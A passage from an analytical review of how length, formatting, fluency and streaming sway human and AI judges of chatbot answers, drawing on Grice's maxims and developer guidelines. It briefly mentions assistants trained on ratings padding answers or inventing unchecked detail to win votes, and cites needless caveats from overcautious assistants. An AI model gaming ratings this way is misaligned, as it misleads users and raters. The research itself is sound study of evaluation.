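
| Judge | People chose the more informative answer | People chose the less informative answer |
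|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% |

All four judges did worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance when people preferred the less informative answer. People did so in only 32 per cent of pairs, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5 per cent. Without the pictures, its accuracy fell by just one point.

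Zou and colleagues assume that people who chose the less informative answer did so because the other was wrong. Some may have wanted a shorter answer, in which case the figures overstate how often false detail fooled the judges. But the park example shows that this does happen, and removing the pictures had only a tiny effect, which suggests that the judges were hardly checking the answers.

To control for length, the researchers also had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair, without adding information, until the two were within five words of each other. The gap between GPT-4o's two accuracy figures shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Most of the effect of detail therefore did not depend on length.

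Zou and colleagues go further and call the preference for informative answers the root cause of length bias. Comparing answers of equal length can't establish that, because the claim has to be tested on answers with equal information but different lengths. In that test, three of Soumik's five judges still preferred the longer answer.

An invented park name is worse than padding because it leaves the user with a false belief. The problem also arises without pictures. A rater who can't check a claim about egg sizes is in much the same position as a judge that ignores the photograph, and people tend to perceive longer answers as more factual. If raters reward detail they haven't checked, preference training will teach an assistant to supply it.

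When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o first correct both answers against the picture and then compare them with the corrected text, its accuracy on the difficult pairs rose from 26.3 to 45.3 per cent, which is still below chance.

### The share that belongs to content

Most of these judges are models, and people may weigh length differently. *MTalk-Bench (2025)*, a test of spoken assistants, reports a bias towards longer answers of 17.3 per cent among model judges and 12.9 per cent among people. Hu and colleagues also collected votes from 25 people who work with language models, and the votes allow a rough estimate of how much content matters.

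The human voters compared GPT-4's detailed and concise answers first with its ordinary answers, then with reference answers it had written to fall in the same 200-word range. Evaluators also use this kind of matching to correct for length bias. Detailed answers won 61.6 per cent of the votes against ordinary answers, 11.6 points above an even split, and 56.0 per cent against references of similar length, 6.0 points above. Concise answers were 39.2 points below an even split against ordinary answers and 20.4 points below against references of similar length. In both cases, matching the lengths reduced the gap from an even split by about 48 per cent.

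The 48 per cent attributed to length probably includes some preference for information, because matching lengths also changed the content. A 500-word reference usually contains more facts than a 350-word one. The remaining 52 per cent might include a liking for better wording or layout. It might also include some effect of length, because the length ranges were wide. The concise answers averaged 112 words, while the references in the shortest range averaged 146.

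The figure is not stable either. With GPT-4 as the judge, matching removed 66 per cent of the margin for detailed answers and 37 per cent of the margin for concise ones.

Content could therefore account for anywhere from well under half to nearly all of the human preference for longer answers in these data. Among model judges, Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers that added no facts but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, so the answer depends on the model. To narrow the range for people, researchers would need to have them judge answers that vary the number of correct claims independently of the number of words.

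## What formatting and fluent writing do for a reader

Formatting and clear wording can save a reader time and prevent mistakes without adding any information. For example, bold type can help a cook find the cooking time, a benefit that counting an answer's claims would not measure. But formatting and clear wording can also make an answer seem more accurate than it is.

### The case for polish

In the 1990s Jakob Nielsen and John Morkes wrote five versions of a website about Nebraska and tested how people read them, using the same tasks for each (Nielsen, 1997, *How Users Read on the Web*). The control version used promotional prose, such as "Nebraska is filled with internationally recognized attractions". The concise version had about half as many words. The scannable version kept the promotional text but laid it out for skimming, with features such as bulleted lists. The objective version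 dropped the boasting, and the fifth version was concise, scannable and objective.

The researchers timed how long people took to find facts, such as the date Nebraska became a state, and counted their wrong answers. They also tested what people remembered and asked how satisfied they were, according to Wylie Communications' *Increase understanding, memory, satisfaction* (2022). Nielsen and Morkes report in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* (1997) that measured usability was 58 per cent higher for the concise version, 47 per cent higher for the scannable one, 27 per cent higher for the objective one and 124 per cent higher for the combined one.

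The scannable version is the best evidence that formatting helps readers, because its text was the same as the control's, so the gain can't have come from extra information. But the usability score combines performance with satisfaction, so people may have found facts much faster, or only slightly faster while enjoying the site more.

People liked the objective version better, as Nielsen had expected. They also worked faster, made fewer errors and remembered more, which he had not expected. He suspects that exaggeration slows readers down because they have to filter it out to reach the facts. If so, a heading like "THE SECRET TO A SOFT YOLK" would slow a cook down.

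The concise version is harder to interpret. Its sample paragraph names the same six attractions as the control but leaves out how many people visited each. That helps a reader who wants a list of places to go but hurts one who wants to avoid crowds.

A layout can also help when it doesn't change how often people are right. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Consumers benefit from simplified information disclosure* describes an experiment in which people chose between two loan offers, with the terms in either a standard or a simplified format. Most could identify the better offer in either format, but the simplified one took less time and effort, so their choices alone would not show most of the benefit.

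Plain wording may make people read more carefully. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) analyses more than 30,000 headline experiments at *The Washington Post* and the website Upworthy. Readers preferred headlines with common words and simple phrasing. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public also paid more attention to the simpler headlines and processed them more deeply.

Not every change of format matters. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), eighteen graduate students looked at AI answers to hard questions, with the reasoning shown in three formats: a debate between models, a list of attempts with a vote tally, and a graph. Comprehension was 79 per cent for the debate and 82 per cent for each of the other two. But each student saw only two questions in each format, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

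On this evidence, good formatting is part of quality, though how much of it users want depends on the task. Correcting votes for formatting therefore risks removing some of the effect of quality too, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) warns in an analysis of votes on French AI answers.

### Why easy text seems true

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that people use it to judge whether a claim is true. They want to know whether the claim fits with what they already know, is consistent, has evidence behind it, is accepted by other people and comes from a credible source. They can judge this by working through the details, which takes effort, or by how easy the claim is to process. According to Schwarz, people tend to agree with claims that are easy to process.

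In the lens model, ease of reading is a cue. It has some value because a claim that fits with what the reader knows is easier to take in and probably more likely to be true. But familiar words and a tidy layout also make false claims easier to read. Someone who has never boiled an egg will read "sixteen minutes" as smoothly as "six minutes".

Ease of reading also affects how intelligent a writer seems. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4 per cent admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Five experiments in Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) suggest that this backfires. In the first, he took excerpts from graduate school applications and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. Students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated how sure they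 were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67 and the reworded ones −2.1.

Replacing words mechanically can produce bad prose, so the students may have been giving lower ratings for clumsiness. The second experiment therefore compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and the third simplified a sociology abstract instead of making it harder. The last two experiments kept the wording the same and made the print harder to read. Students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

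| What made the text harder to read | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| A more complex translation of Descartes, with the author named | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translation, with the author not named | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Long words in a sociology abstract | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| A difficult italic font | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Faint, streaky printing | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Of these studies, the font experiment best isolates the effect of presentation. The words were identical, and the instructions were in the same font as the applicant's text, so the students had no reason to think the applicant had chosen it. Because the experimenter chose the font, it was no evidence of the applicant's intelligence, and few raters would defend marking someone down for it.

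The faint printing had the opposite effect. Oppenheimer attributes this to students seeing that the printer was low on toner and overcorrecting for it. Telling raters to ignore formatting could go wrong in the same way, by making them suspicious of a table that the answer needed.

The effects are less certain than the paper suggests. If wording made no difference, differences as large as those in the first experiment would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, according to the test statistic Oppenheimer gives, but the paper reports a figure below 5 per cent. The font result passes the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in one direction. Oppenheimer also notes that Stanford students may be unusually willing to struggle through hard prose, and that a long word is sometimes the best choice.

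In laboratories, learners think they know material better when it is easy to process, even when they score no better on tests. In *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, Serra asks whether the ways researchers make text hard to read resemble anything in a real classroom. The same doubt applies to AI answers, since assistants rarely reply in a hard-to-read font such as a difficult italic. Two competently written answers probably differ much less in ease of reading than the texts in these experiments.

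Oppenheimer's results also don't explain why raters like length. If ease of reading were all that mattered, raters would favour short, common words, which would help most users. The danger is that readers may trust an answer because it is easy to read instead of checking it.

### Confident wording and missed errors

A confident tone can make checking seem unnecessary. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each text, another marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

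The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive texts. They also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A reader who preferred the more confident texts in this case would have chosen the less accurate ones.

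Assertiveness correlated with the quality ratings at 0.68, but good answers may sound more assertive. The comparison of error counts is better evidence, though the researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

A reader's impression of one quality can also affect their judgement of unrelated ones. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. A pleasant layout could plausibly make a text seem more factual in the same way.

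These results come from older models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, and the error rates would be different today. But the crowdworkers were misled by tone, and better models won't necessarily prevent this mistake. As errors become rarer and subtler, people may find them harder to spot.

Hosking and colleagues also found that texts with more complex language got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.53. The two studies made text complex in different ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Oppenheimer's. Hosking and colleagues told the models to write like an expert and counted fewer factual errors in the resulting texts, so the raters may have been right to prefer them. Oppenheimer used a thesaurus to swap in longer words, which added no expertise.

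Appearing well sourced raises a similar problem. Nielsen found that links to other sites made a page more credible, because readers took them as a sign that its writers had researched the subject. Links also let readers check claims, but voters have rewarded even irrelevant citations.

### The same text, streamed or shown at once

In all these comparisons of tone, the words changed along with the style. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a case where the words stayed the same. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text on screen as the model writes it. Chen and colleagues studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, as on Arena.

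In March 2026 the site began reusing old answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening question, the visitor got either a new answer or a stored one at random. New answers streamed as usual, and the median one took 4.3 seconds to finish. The programmers had meant stored answers to look streamed too, but a bug cut the pauses short, so the median stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

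Appearing at once, as stored answers did, lowered an answer's chance of winning a vote by 25.8 percentage points, comparing answers to the same question and leaving out ties. For comparison, in a much larger set of votes on the same site, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 points more often.

Because of the random draw, visitors who saw stored answers were much like those who saw new ones. But a new answer and a stored answer to the same question can differ in wording, so Chen and colleagues looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes first as new answers and later as stored ones. These texts won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when they streamed and 29 per cent when they appeared at once.

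Because the texts were identical, differences in facts, mistakes or headings can't explain the gap. This second comparison wasn't randomized, so a text might have faced stronger rivals when it appeared at once. But controlling for the rival model and the length of its answer made little difference. Outdated stored answers don't explain the result of the random draw either, since leaving out questions that depended on the date barely changed it.

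Voters described differences in delivery as if they were differences in content, although delivery doesn't change the text and so isn't strictly polish. When a text appeared at once, they were 23.2 points less likely to call it complete, 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect. A developer who read only these comments would try to fix the content of an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

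The site's designers had expected the opposite, that faster answers would seem more fluent and reliable. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Text that appears gradually may seem to have taken more work, as a travel search can when the site displays the airlines it is searching. Or people may read along as the text appears but skim a block that arrives all at once. A longer wait alone doesn't seem to make people prefer an answer, because among streamed answers the slower ones didn't win detectably more often.

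If voters are rewarding visible effort, they are being misled, since the model did the same work for both versions. If streaming makes people read more closely, it helps them, and voters who called the block of text incomplete may have been describing what they took in. The votes don't show which explanation is right, but researchers could find out by asking voters a few questions about what the answer said.

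### How long AI prose takes to read

If fluent writing helps readers, it should save them effort. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) compared 496 news articles by human writers with rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to keep all the facts and add none.

Cekini and colleagues trained a model on earlier eye-tracking recordings to predict how long readers spend on each word, then added up its predictions for these articles. They did not track the eyes of anyone reading the articles.

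| | Human articles | AI rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Average words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites would save a reader about a second and a half in two minutes. They are shorter, but they use longer and rarer words, which people read more slowly. The words are easier to predict from context, which partly makes up for this. The rewrites that cut the most words tended to have the largest increases in predicted reading time per word, so a word count overstates how much effort a shorter text saves.

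The predicted difference is only 3.5 milliseconds per word, while the model's predictions for a single text are off by about 15 milliseconds on average. Errors of that size can cancel out over hundreds of articles, but only if the model doesn't err more in one direction for AI prose than for human prose. The training texts were newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopedia entries, so its predictions for AI prose may be systematically off. The comparison also covers only continuous prose, whereas much of the polish in AI answers consists of headings, lists and bold type.

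### A test for helpful formatting

Formatting helps readers if it lets them find the right answer faster. If it only raises readers' ratings, the extra points reflect a taste or a mistake. Researchers could test this by preparing plain and formatted versions of answers to questions with known solutions, using the same words in both. They would show each person one version at random, time how long the person takes to solve the problem, and check the solution. A second group would rate the answers.

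People need a reason to get the solution right. In online experiments on terms and conditions, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019) paid participants about ten pence for each correct answer about what they had read. The same payment would suit this test.

The test must also include some wrong answers. Bold type helps a cook find the cooking time just as quickly when the time is wrong, such as "sixteen minutes" for a soft-boiled egg that needs six. If every answer were correct, the test would show this speed only as a benefit and could not detect misplaced trust.

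Formatting could well save time on correct answers and also make people less likely to question wrong ones. Suppose it saves ten seconds on every correct answer but leads people to accept one in twenty wrong answers that they would otherwise have caught. If an assistant is wrong once in a hundred answers, then over 2,000 answers the formatting saves five and a half hours and causes one extra mistake. If the assistant is wrong one time in five, the formatting saves about four and a half hours and causes twenty extra mistakes. Whether formatting does more good than harm could therefore depend on how often the assistant is wrong.

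## Grice's maxims of quantity and manner as a standard for answers

Readers can also go wrong by assuming that every detail in an answer is there for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why people assume this and proposed rules for how much a speaker should say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he compared talking to helping someone mend a car. If the other person needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

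### What the maxims require

Grice's cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute whatever the conversation needs at that point, given the purpose that the participants accept. He divided the more specific maxims into four groups. Quality covers truth and evidence, and relation consists of the single instruction "Be relevant". Quantity has two maxims:

- "Make your contribution as informative as is required", given what the exchange is for.
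- "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required."

Manner concerns how speakers say things. Its general rule is to be clear, and Grice's more specific rules are to avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

The padded egg answer breaks the rule about brevity, but it hardly breaks the maxim against giving too much information, since it adds almost none. The useful answer breaks that maxim for a cook who needs none of the adjustments. The short answer gives too little information for a cook with a large egg.

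Grice doubted whether he needed the maxim against saying too much. One could argue that giving too much information merely wastes time and isn't a failure to cooperate. He replied that surplus information can raise side issues and may mislead hearers into thinking there is some point to it. But he also thought the maxim of relevance might already exclude it. A remark about the history of egg timers is irrelevant to boiling an egg, so a speaker who stuck to relevant points would leave it out anyway.

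This second doubt is reasonable for trivia, but less so for the sentence about mountains, which is relevant to boiling eggs even though not every cook will find it useful.

Grice also thought people would judge a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who said something false. He mentioned maxims outside his scheme, such as "Be polite", which might justify opening an answer with "Great question!" He admitted that he had written his maxims as if the only purpose of talk were to exchange information efficiently, and he called this too narrow.

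### How extra detail misleads

Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without saying it. In one of his examples, A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. A assumes that B is cooperating, so the remark about prison must have a point. It would have one if B thought the friend might be dishonest. B knows that A can work this out, and so has suggested it without saying it.

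The same reasoning can go wrong with an answer about eggs. Suppose an assistant writes, "Lower it into boiling water in a steel pan and cook for six minutes." The reader assumes the writer mentioned steel for a reason, most obviously that the pan's material affects the cooking time. A cook with an enamel pan might then add a minute to be safe and end up with a firmer yolk. Checking the answer claim by claim would not catch this problem, because the answer contains no false statement.

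The assumption helps readers when the details do matter. Someone who reads "a medium egg straight from the fridge" can infer that size and temperature affect the cooking time, even before the useful answer gives the adjustments.

Grice also considered a speaker who, when asked whether something is true, adds that it is certain and gives the evidence. If this seems like rambling, the hearer may begin to doubt that the speaker is as certain as he claims. If it seems deliberate, it suggests that the matter is controversial. By this reasoning, an assistant that offers many assurances should make readers suspicious. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues mostly didn't react that way, since they missed more errors when a text sounded assertive.

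These inferences depend on the belief that the writer chose the words for a purpose. That belief becomes unreliable when an assistant pads out of habit because padding earned high scores in training. New users may read meaning into details that have none, while experienced users may learn to skim and miss a sentence that matters, such as the one about mountains when they are camping at 2,000 metres.

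### Do people follow the maxims?

Most experiments on saying too much have studied how people pick out objects. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, found that speakers included unnecessary detail almost a third of the time. Listeners didn't rate these descriptions as worse than concise ones, but the extra words led to eye movements that suggested confusion. In "Put the apple on the towel in the box", for example, "on the towel" is unnecessary if there is only one apple, and a listener may briefly think the apple should go on the towel.

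The surplus phrase hindered listeners in a way that showed in their eye movements but not in their ratings. In preference comparisons, extra words in an answer may therefore do harm even if raters don't mark it down for them. But this was only one surplus phrase, and listeners might well have noticed fifty-two surplus words.

Degen and colleagues (2020), in *When Redundancy Is Useful*, argued that some apparently unnecessary words are rational. Their model assumes that words fit objects imperfectly. People can disagree about whether a pin is small, but rarely about whether it is blue. Suppose a speaker wants the small blue pin, and the other two are a large blue one and a large red one. Strictly, "small" is enough. But say that "small" fits the right pin to degree 0.8 and each of the others to degree 0.2, and that the listener chooses in proportion to fit:

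chance of the right pin = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 67 per cent

Now add "blue", which fits a blue pin to degree 0.99 and a red one to degree 0.01, and multiply the two fits for each pin:

chance of the right pin = 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.198 + 0.002) = 80 per cent

A logically redundant word can prevent some mistakes. Adding "blue" when "small" alone would identify the object helps much more than adding "small" when "blue" alone would, because "blue" already leaves little doubt. This fits the finding that speakers add unneeded colours more often than unneeded sizes. Repeating a cooking time could help in a similar way if the reader might have misread it.

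Following the maxims exactly is also hard for a computer. Dale and Reiter, in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, discuss programs that describe an object so that a reader can identify it. An early method by Dale chose the property that ruled out the most other objects, then repeated this with those remaining until only the right object was left. The resulting description can be longer than necessary. Suppose you want a mug that is tall, chipped and blue, and there are six others in the cupboard. "Blue" rules out four of them, so the program picks it first. One of the remaining two is short and the other isn't chipped, so the program adds "tall" and "chipped". If those two words alone would have ruled out all six mugs, "blue" was unnecessary. Reiter showed that finding the shortest description is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every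 case.

Dale and Reiter distinguish a strict reading of "no more than required" from a loose one. On the strict reading, a description may contain no unnecessary words, and programmers have to enforce this as a separate rule. On the loose reading, speakers just shouldn't go out of their way to add unneeded information. Dale and Reiter prefer the loose reading, which they think a program will satisfy automatically if it works through a list of goals and stops once it has met them all. People don't seem to produce the shortest possible descriptions.

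They also point out that a word can serve a goal other than identification. If there is only one table in the room and somebody asks you to sit by the newly painted table, the speaker is probably warning you not to touch it.

The loose reading gives little protection against padding in an assistant trained on ratings, though it fits an editor's common sense. Dale and Reiter were considering programs whose goals concerned the reader's understanding, and they left open whether their argument extends beyond describing objects. In preference training the goal is a higher score, so the loose reading allows the assistant to include "Great question!" if it raises the score.

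*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) examines a cooperative task in which one model acts on messages about what to build. For every model tested, the length of a message correlated only weakly with whether the next move was right, and the shortest messages weren't reliably worse than longer ones. Their content mattered more, especially when the stronger of two models was doing the building.

### What changes with an assistant

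Grice had in mind people who share a lot of background. A friend in your kitchen can see the size of the egg, knows whether you have cooked one before, and can explain if you look puzzled. An assistant usually has only the typed question and can't see whether a word like "medium" has confused the reader.

Grice wrote that people often give information, like money, without knowing what the recipient will use it for. He thought a speaker should presumably include a detail if it would let the hearer answer a variety of later questions alone. This is a good argument for including the sentence about large and small eggs, since that sentence covers many cooks.

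Follow-up questions weaken the argument. A user who can ask "What about a large egg?" loses little from a short first answer. But people can only ask about things they know matter, so a camper who has never heard that altitude affects cooking won't ask about it. Some people also read an answer only once, or copy it into a message to someone who can't ask anything. A follow-up can't repair an overlong answer, because the user has already spent the time reading it.

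In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) adapt the maxims to assistants and add two more. Benevolence means avoiding insensitivity and harm, and refusing to go along with harmful requests. Transparency means being open about what the assistant knows, what it can do and what it is unwilling to discuss. They keep both parts of the quantity maxim, asking for a "sufficient" amount of information without "unnecessary" details. They acknowledge that both words are partly subjective and depend on the conversation.

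Transparency can conflict with the maxim of quantity, because an assistant that explains the limits of its knowledge has to use more words. Miehling and colleagues note that statements beginning "As an AI language model" frustrate users who want a straight answer. They sensibly don't claim that a good conversation must satisfy every maxim, but they leave open which should take priority when maxims conflict.

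### Auditing answers maxim by maxim

Researchers have used the maxims to label AI answers. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) audits AI answers about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips, by comparing them with the accepted answers to the same questions.

| | AI answers | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Verbose | 69.1% | 5.8% |

The verbose answers contained unnecessary background and context, and long summaries. Yet 49.0 per cent of the AI answers failed to cover the accepted answer fully. If 69.1 per cent were verbose, at least 18 per cent must have been both verbose and incomplete. These answers broke both quantity maxims, and an instruction to write less could have made them even less complete. The problems were worst when users wanted code written, and milder for questions about concepts. People found the AI answers more readable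 than the accepted ones.

A much larger audit covers questions with no accepted answer. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums associated with seven countries. Three fairly small open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, answered them all. A language model then judged each answer separately on quality, quantity, relation and manner.

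The three models did well on quality but tended to be verbose. Gemma followed the quantity maxims best in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic, and the models didn't differ significantly in the other two. Following one maxim didn't guarantee following another. For example, on Indian questions about health, Gemma did best on quantity but worst on manner.

Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 answers, and the table gives the share that each of them accepted as correct.

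| Maxim | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |

The quantity labels are therefore usable for broad comparisons but too noisy to settle an argument about a single answer. Pawar and colleagues also warn that Grice's maxims reflect Western habits and that some communities value elaboration and indirectness more, so they compare models within a country and don't rank the countries.

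Two features of the set-up make the results harder to interpret. The models had to stop after 512 tokens, so some answers may have seemed incomplete only because they were cut off. The instructions for judging quality also treat stating facts without explanation as a violation. "Cook for six minutes" would be a violation, even though it is true and may be all the cook wants. Training an assistant to satisfy this judge would therefore reward longer answers under a criterion meant to measure truthfulness.

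Model judges also mix up the maxims. Miehling and colleagues had three models label 1,000 conversations and compared the models' labels for a sample of 50 with human labels. In one conversation, the user asked which wires to cut to damage a car's engine, and the assistant named some. Llama 3 70B marked the harmful reply as off-topic, even though it was entirely on topic.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tests whether small models recognise the maxims by presenting them with pairs of replies, only one of which breaks a maxim. The reply "A dish" gives too little information when a speaker is asked what she ate for supper. When the question is about a favourite fruit, "Watermelon which is a fruit" is redundant, while "Watermelon which is juicy" counts as acceptable. The test penalises repeating what the hearer already knows but allows new information that the question didn't call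 for. This standard is defensible, though Grice's wording would also allow a stricter one.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives reasons for both longer and shorter answers. It says that answers should be thorough and informative, and that the assistant should take on laborious tasks without complaint. It also says that redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money, since developers generally pay by the token, and that the assistant should avoid repeating itself, hedging excessively and reminding people that it is an AI.

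If a user asks for the capital of France, the answer should say that it is Paris, without an introduction to French culture. If a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the answer could also fit on one line, but "about 100" is not enough, because the reader can't judge an estimate without knowing the assumptions behind it.

OpenAI sets a stricter standard for spoken answers. Somebody planning a thirtieth birthday party should hear a short overview and an offer of more detail, because a full list would overload them. But if the user asks for the causes of the First World War "in detail", a brief summary would be a mistake. OpenAI also advises against closing with "Enjoy!" when the user hasn't signalled the end of the conversation, which rules out the last line of the padded egg answer.

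The document recommends using bold type and lists "judiciously" to help users scan an answer. This resembles Grice's advice to be orderly, and is just as open to interpretation. Most of the length and formatting guidance has the lowest level of authority in the document, so a user's request or even the context can override it.

These rules date from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the guidance on length beyond possible minor edits. They also report that a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI had asked for succinct answers well before then, so writing the standard down evidently wasn't enough. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document.

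Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. It asks Claude to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and lists needless caveats as a fault of over-cautious assistants. This resembles Grice's appeal to the purpose of the exchange. It is easier to check an answer against OpenAI's examples, but they can cover only a few situations, and a model has to work out whether a new question is more like the one about Paris or the one about piano tuners.

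### Which disputes the maxims can settle

Critics have long complained that Grice's maxims are too vague to be useful. The difficulty is the word "required". Two people can accept every maxim and still disagree about whether the sentence on mountains is required, because one is thinking of everybody who might ask about eggs and the other is thinking of a particular cook in Amsterdam.

A formula for verbosity still depends on someone's judgment of what the reader needs. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) compares the number of separate claims in an AI answer with the number in a reference answer, so whoever wrote the reference has already made that judgment. If the short egg answer is the reference, the useful answer has seven claims where two were enough, an excess of five. If the useful answer is the reference, it has no excess, and the short one is missing five claims.

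The maxims settle the easier cases. Almost nobody who wants to boil an egg needs to hear three times that the answer concerns a soft yolk. Someone could defend the compliment as polite, but not the repetition. The maxims also help identify what is wrong with an answer and therefore how to fix it. An editor should cut the repetition from the padded answer, remove the mention of the steel pan because it suggests something false, and add the adjustment for large eggs if the reader might have one.

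To judge the sentence about mountains, the editor needs facts that Grice's theory can't provide, such as how many of the people asking live or camp at high altitude and how much the extra sentence burdens everyone else.

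## How long an answer should be for different tasks

The best length for an answer depends on how much each extra word helps the reader and how much effort it takes to read. A simple model shows this tradeoff, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured for real users.

### A model of the best length

Suppose an answer of n words has this value to the reader:

value = V(1 − e^(−n/k))

V is the most that any answer could be worth, and k sets how quickly the words deliver that value. The reader has 63 per cent of V after k words, 86 per cent after 2k and 95 per cent after 3k, so each word adds less than the one before. Reading each word also subtracts c from the value the reader gets, and the remainder is the net benefit.

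A writer should keep adding words for as long as the next one is worth more than c. The next word adds (V/k)e^(−n/k), and setting this equal to c gives

best length = k ln(V/(kc))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If V is less than kc, even the first word isn't worth reading.

| Task | V | k | c | Best length | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 39 words | 9.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 |
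| Written explanation | 30 | 120 | 0.02 | 303 words | 27.6 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| Same explanation, spoken | 30 | 120 | 0.06 | 171 words | 22.8 | 10.3 | 12.5 |

The lookup might be the cooking time for an egg, and the explanation might cover why eggs cook more slowly in the mountains. The lookup answer is short mainly because a few words deliver most of its value. Tripling V to 30, the explanation's value, would add only 11 words. For a question with a one-word answer, k would be smaller still. If k is 2, the best length is 11 words.

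In the spoken case, each word is three times as burdensome because a listener can't skim. The best length is therefore 132 words shorter, and the listener misses 24 per cent of the possible value instead of 8 per cent.

An answer that is slightly too long or too short is almost as useful as one of the best length. Even at half the best length, a written explanation loses only 14 per cent of its net benefit, and at twice the best length it loses 18 per cent.

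In the model, the most useful words come first. But the padded egg answer doesn't reach the cooking time until its thirty-eighth word, when almost all its value would already have been assigned. The model also doesn't account for false statements, or for true details that mislead because they seem to have a point, as Grice warned. It treats every word as equally hard to read and leaves out the effect of headings that let people skip. It describes a single reader, although a beginner and an expert who ask the same question may need very different amounts of text.

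### Leaving details for a follow-up question

An assistant can also leave a detail out and supply it if the user asks. Suppose the detail adds 100 words, which take 2 units of effort to read, and asking for it later takes 5 units, including reading the reply. If p is the share of users who want the detail, leaving it out takes an average of 5p units per user, compared with 2 for including it. The detail therefore belongs in the answer when 5p is greater than 2, which means more than 40 per cent of users want it.

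The threshold is higher for a spoken answer. Asking again takes 5 units of effort when the reply is written, 3 to ask and 2 to read it. Listening takes 0.06 units a word, so hearing 100 words takes 6 units, and asking for them and hearing them takes 9. This raises the threshold to 6 out of 9, or 67 per cent.

These figures are for a case where everyone who needs the detail knows to ask for it. Suppose the detail is worth 20 to each user who needs it, but only half of them would think to ask. The average loss from leaving it out is then 12.5 for each user who needs it, and the threshold for including it in a written answer falls to 16 per cent.

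Designers can make it easier to ask for more detail. *Improving Search Results Quality by Customizing Summary Lengths* (Kaisser, Hearst and Lowe, 2008) describes an experiment by Paek and colleagues in which people could click on search results to see more text. They found answers faster and more accurately than with an ordinary list of results, and 11 of the 18 participants liked this design best. If the effort of asking falls from 3 to 0.5 because people only have to click, the threshold for written answers rises to 80 per cent, so most details could stay hidden until somebody wants them.

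### How much context people want

Researchers were studying how much text to return with an answer long before chatbots. In *What Makes a Good Answer?*, Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003) tested a question-answering system on 32 students with a background in computer science. The system took its answers from an encyclopedia and was always right. The students saw the exact answer alone or together with the sentence, paragraph or whole document it came from.

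Just over half of the participants preferred the paragraph, 23 per cent the document and 20 per cent the sentence. One person preferred the exact answer alone. Participants complained that a sentence often added nothing to the exact answer, since "he was born on March 14, 1879" gives no more information than the date alone.

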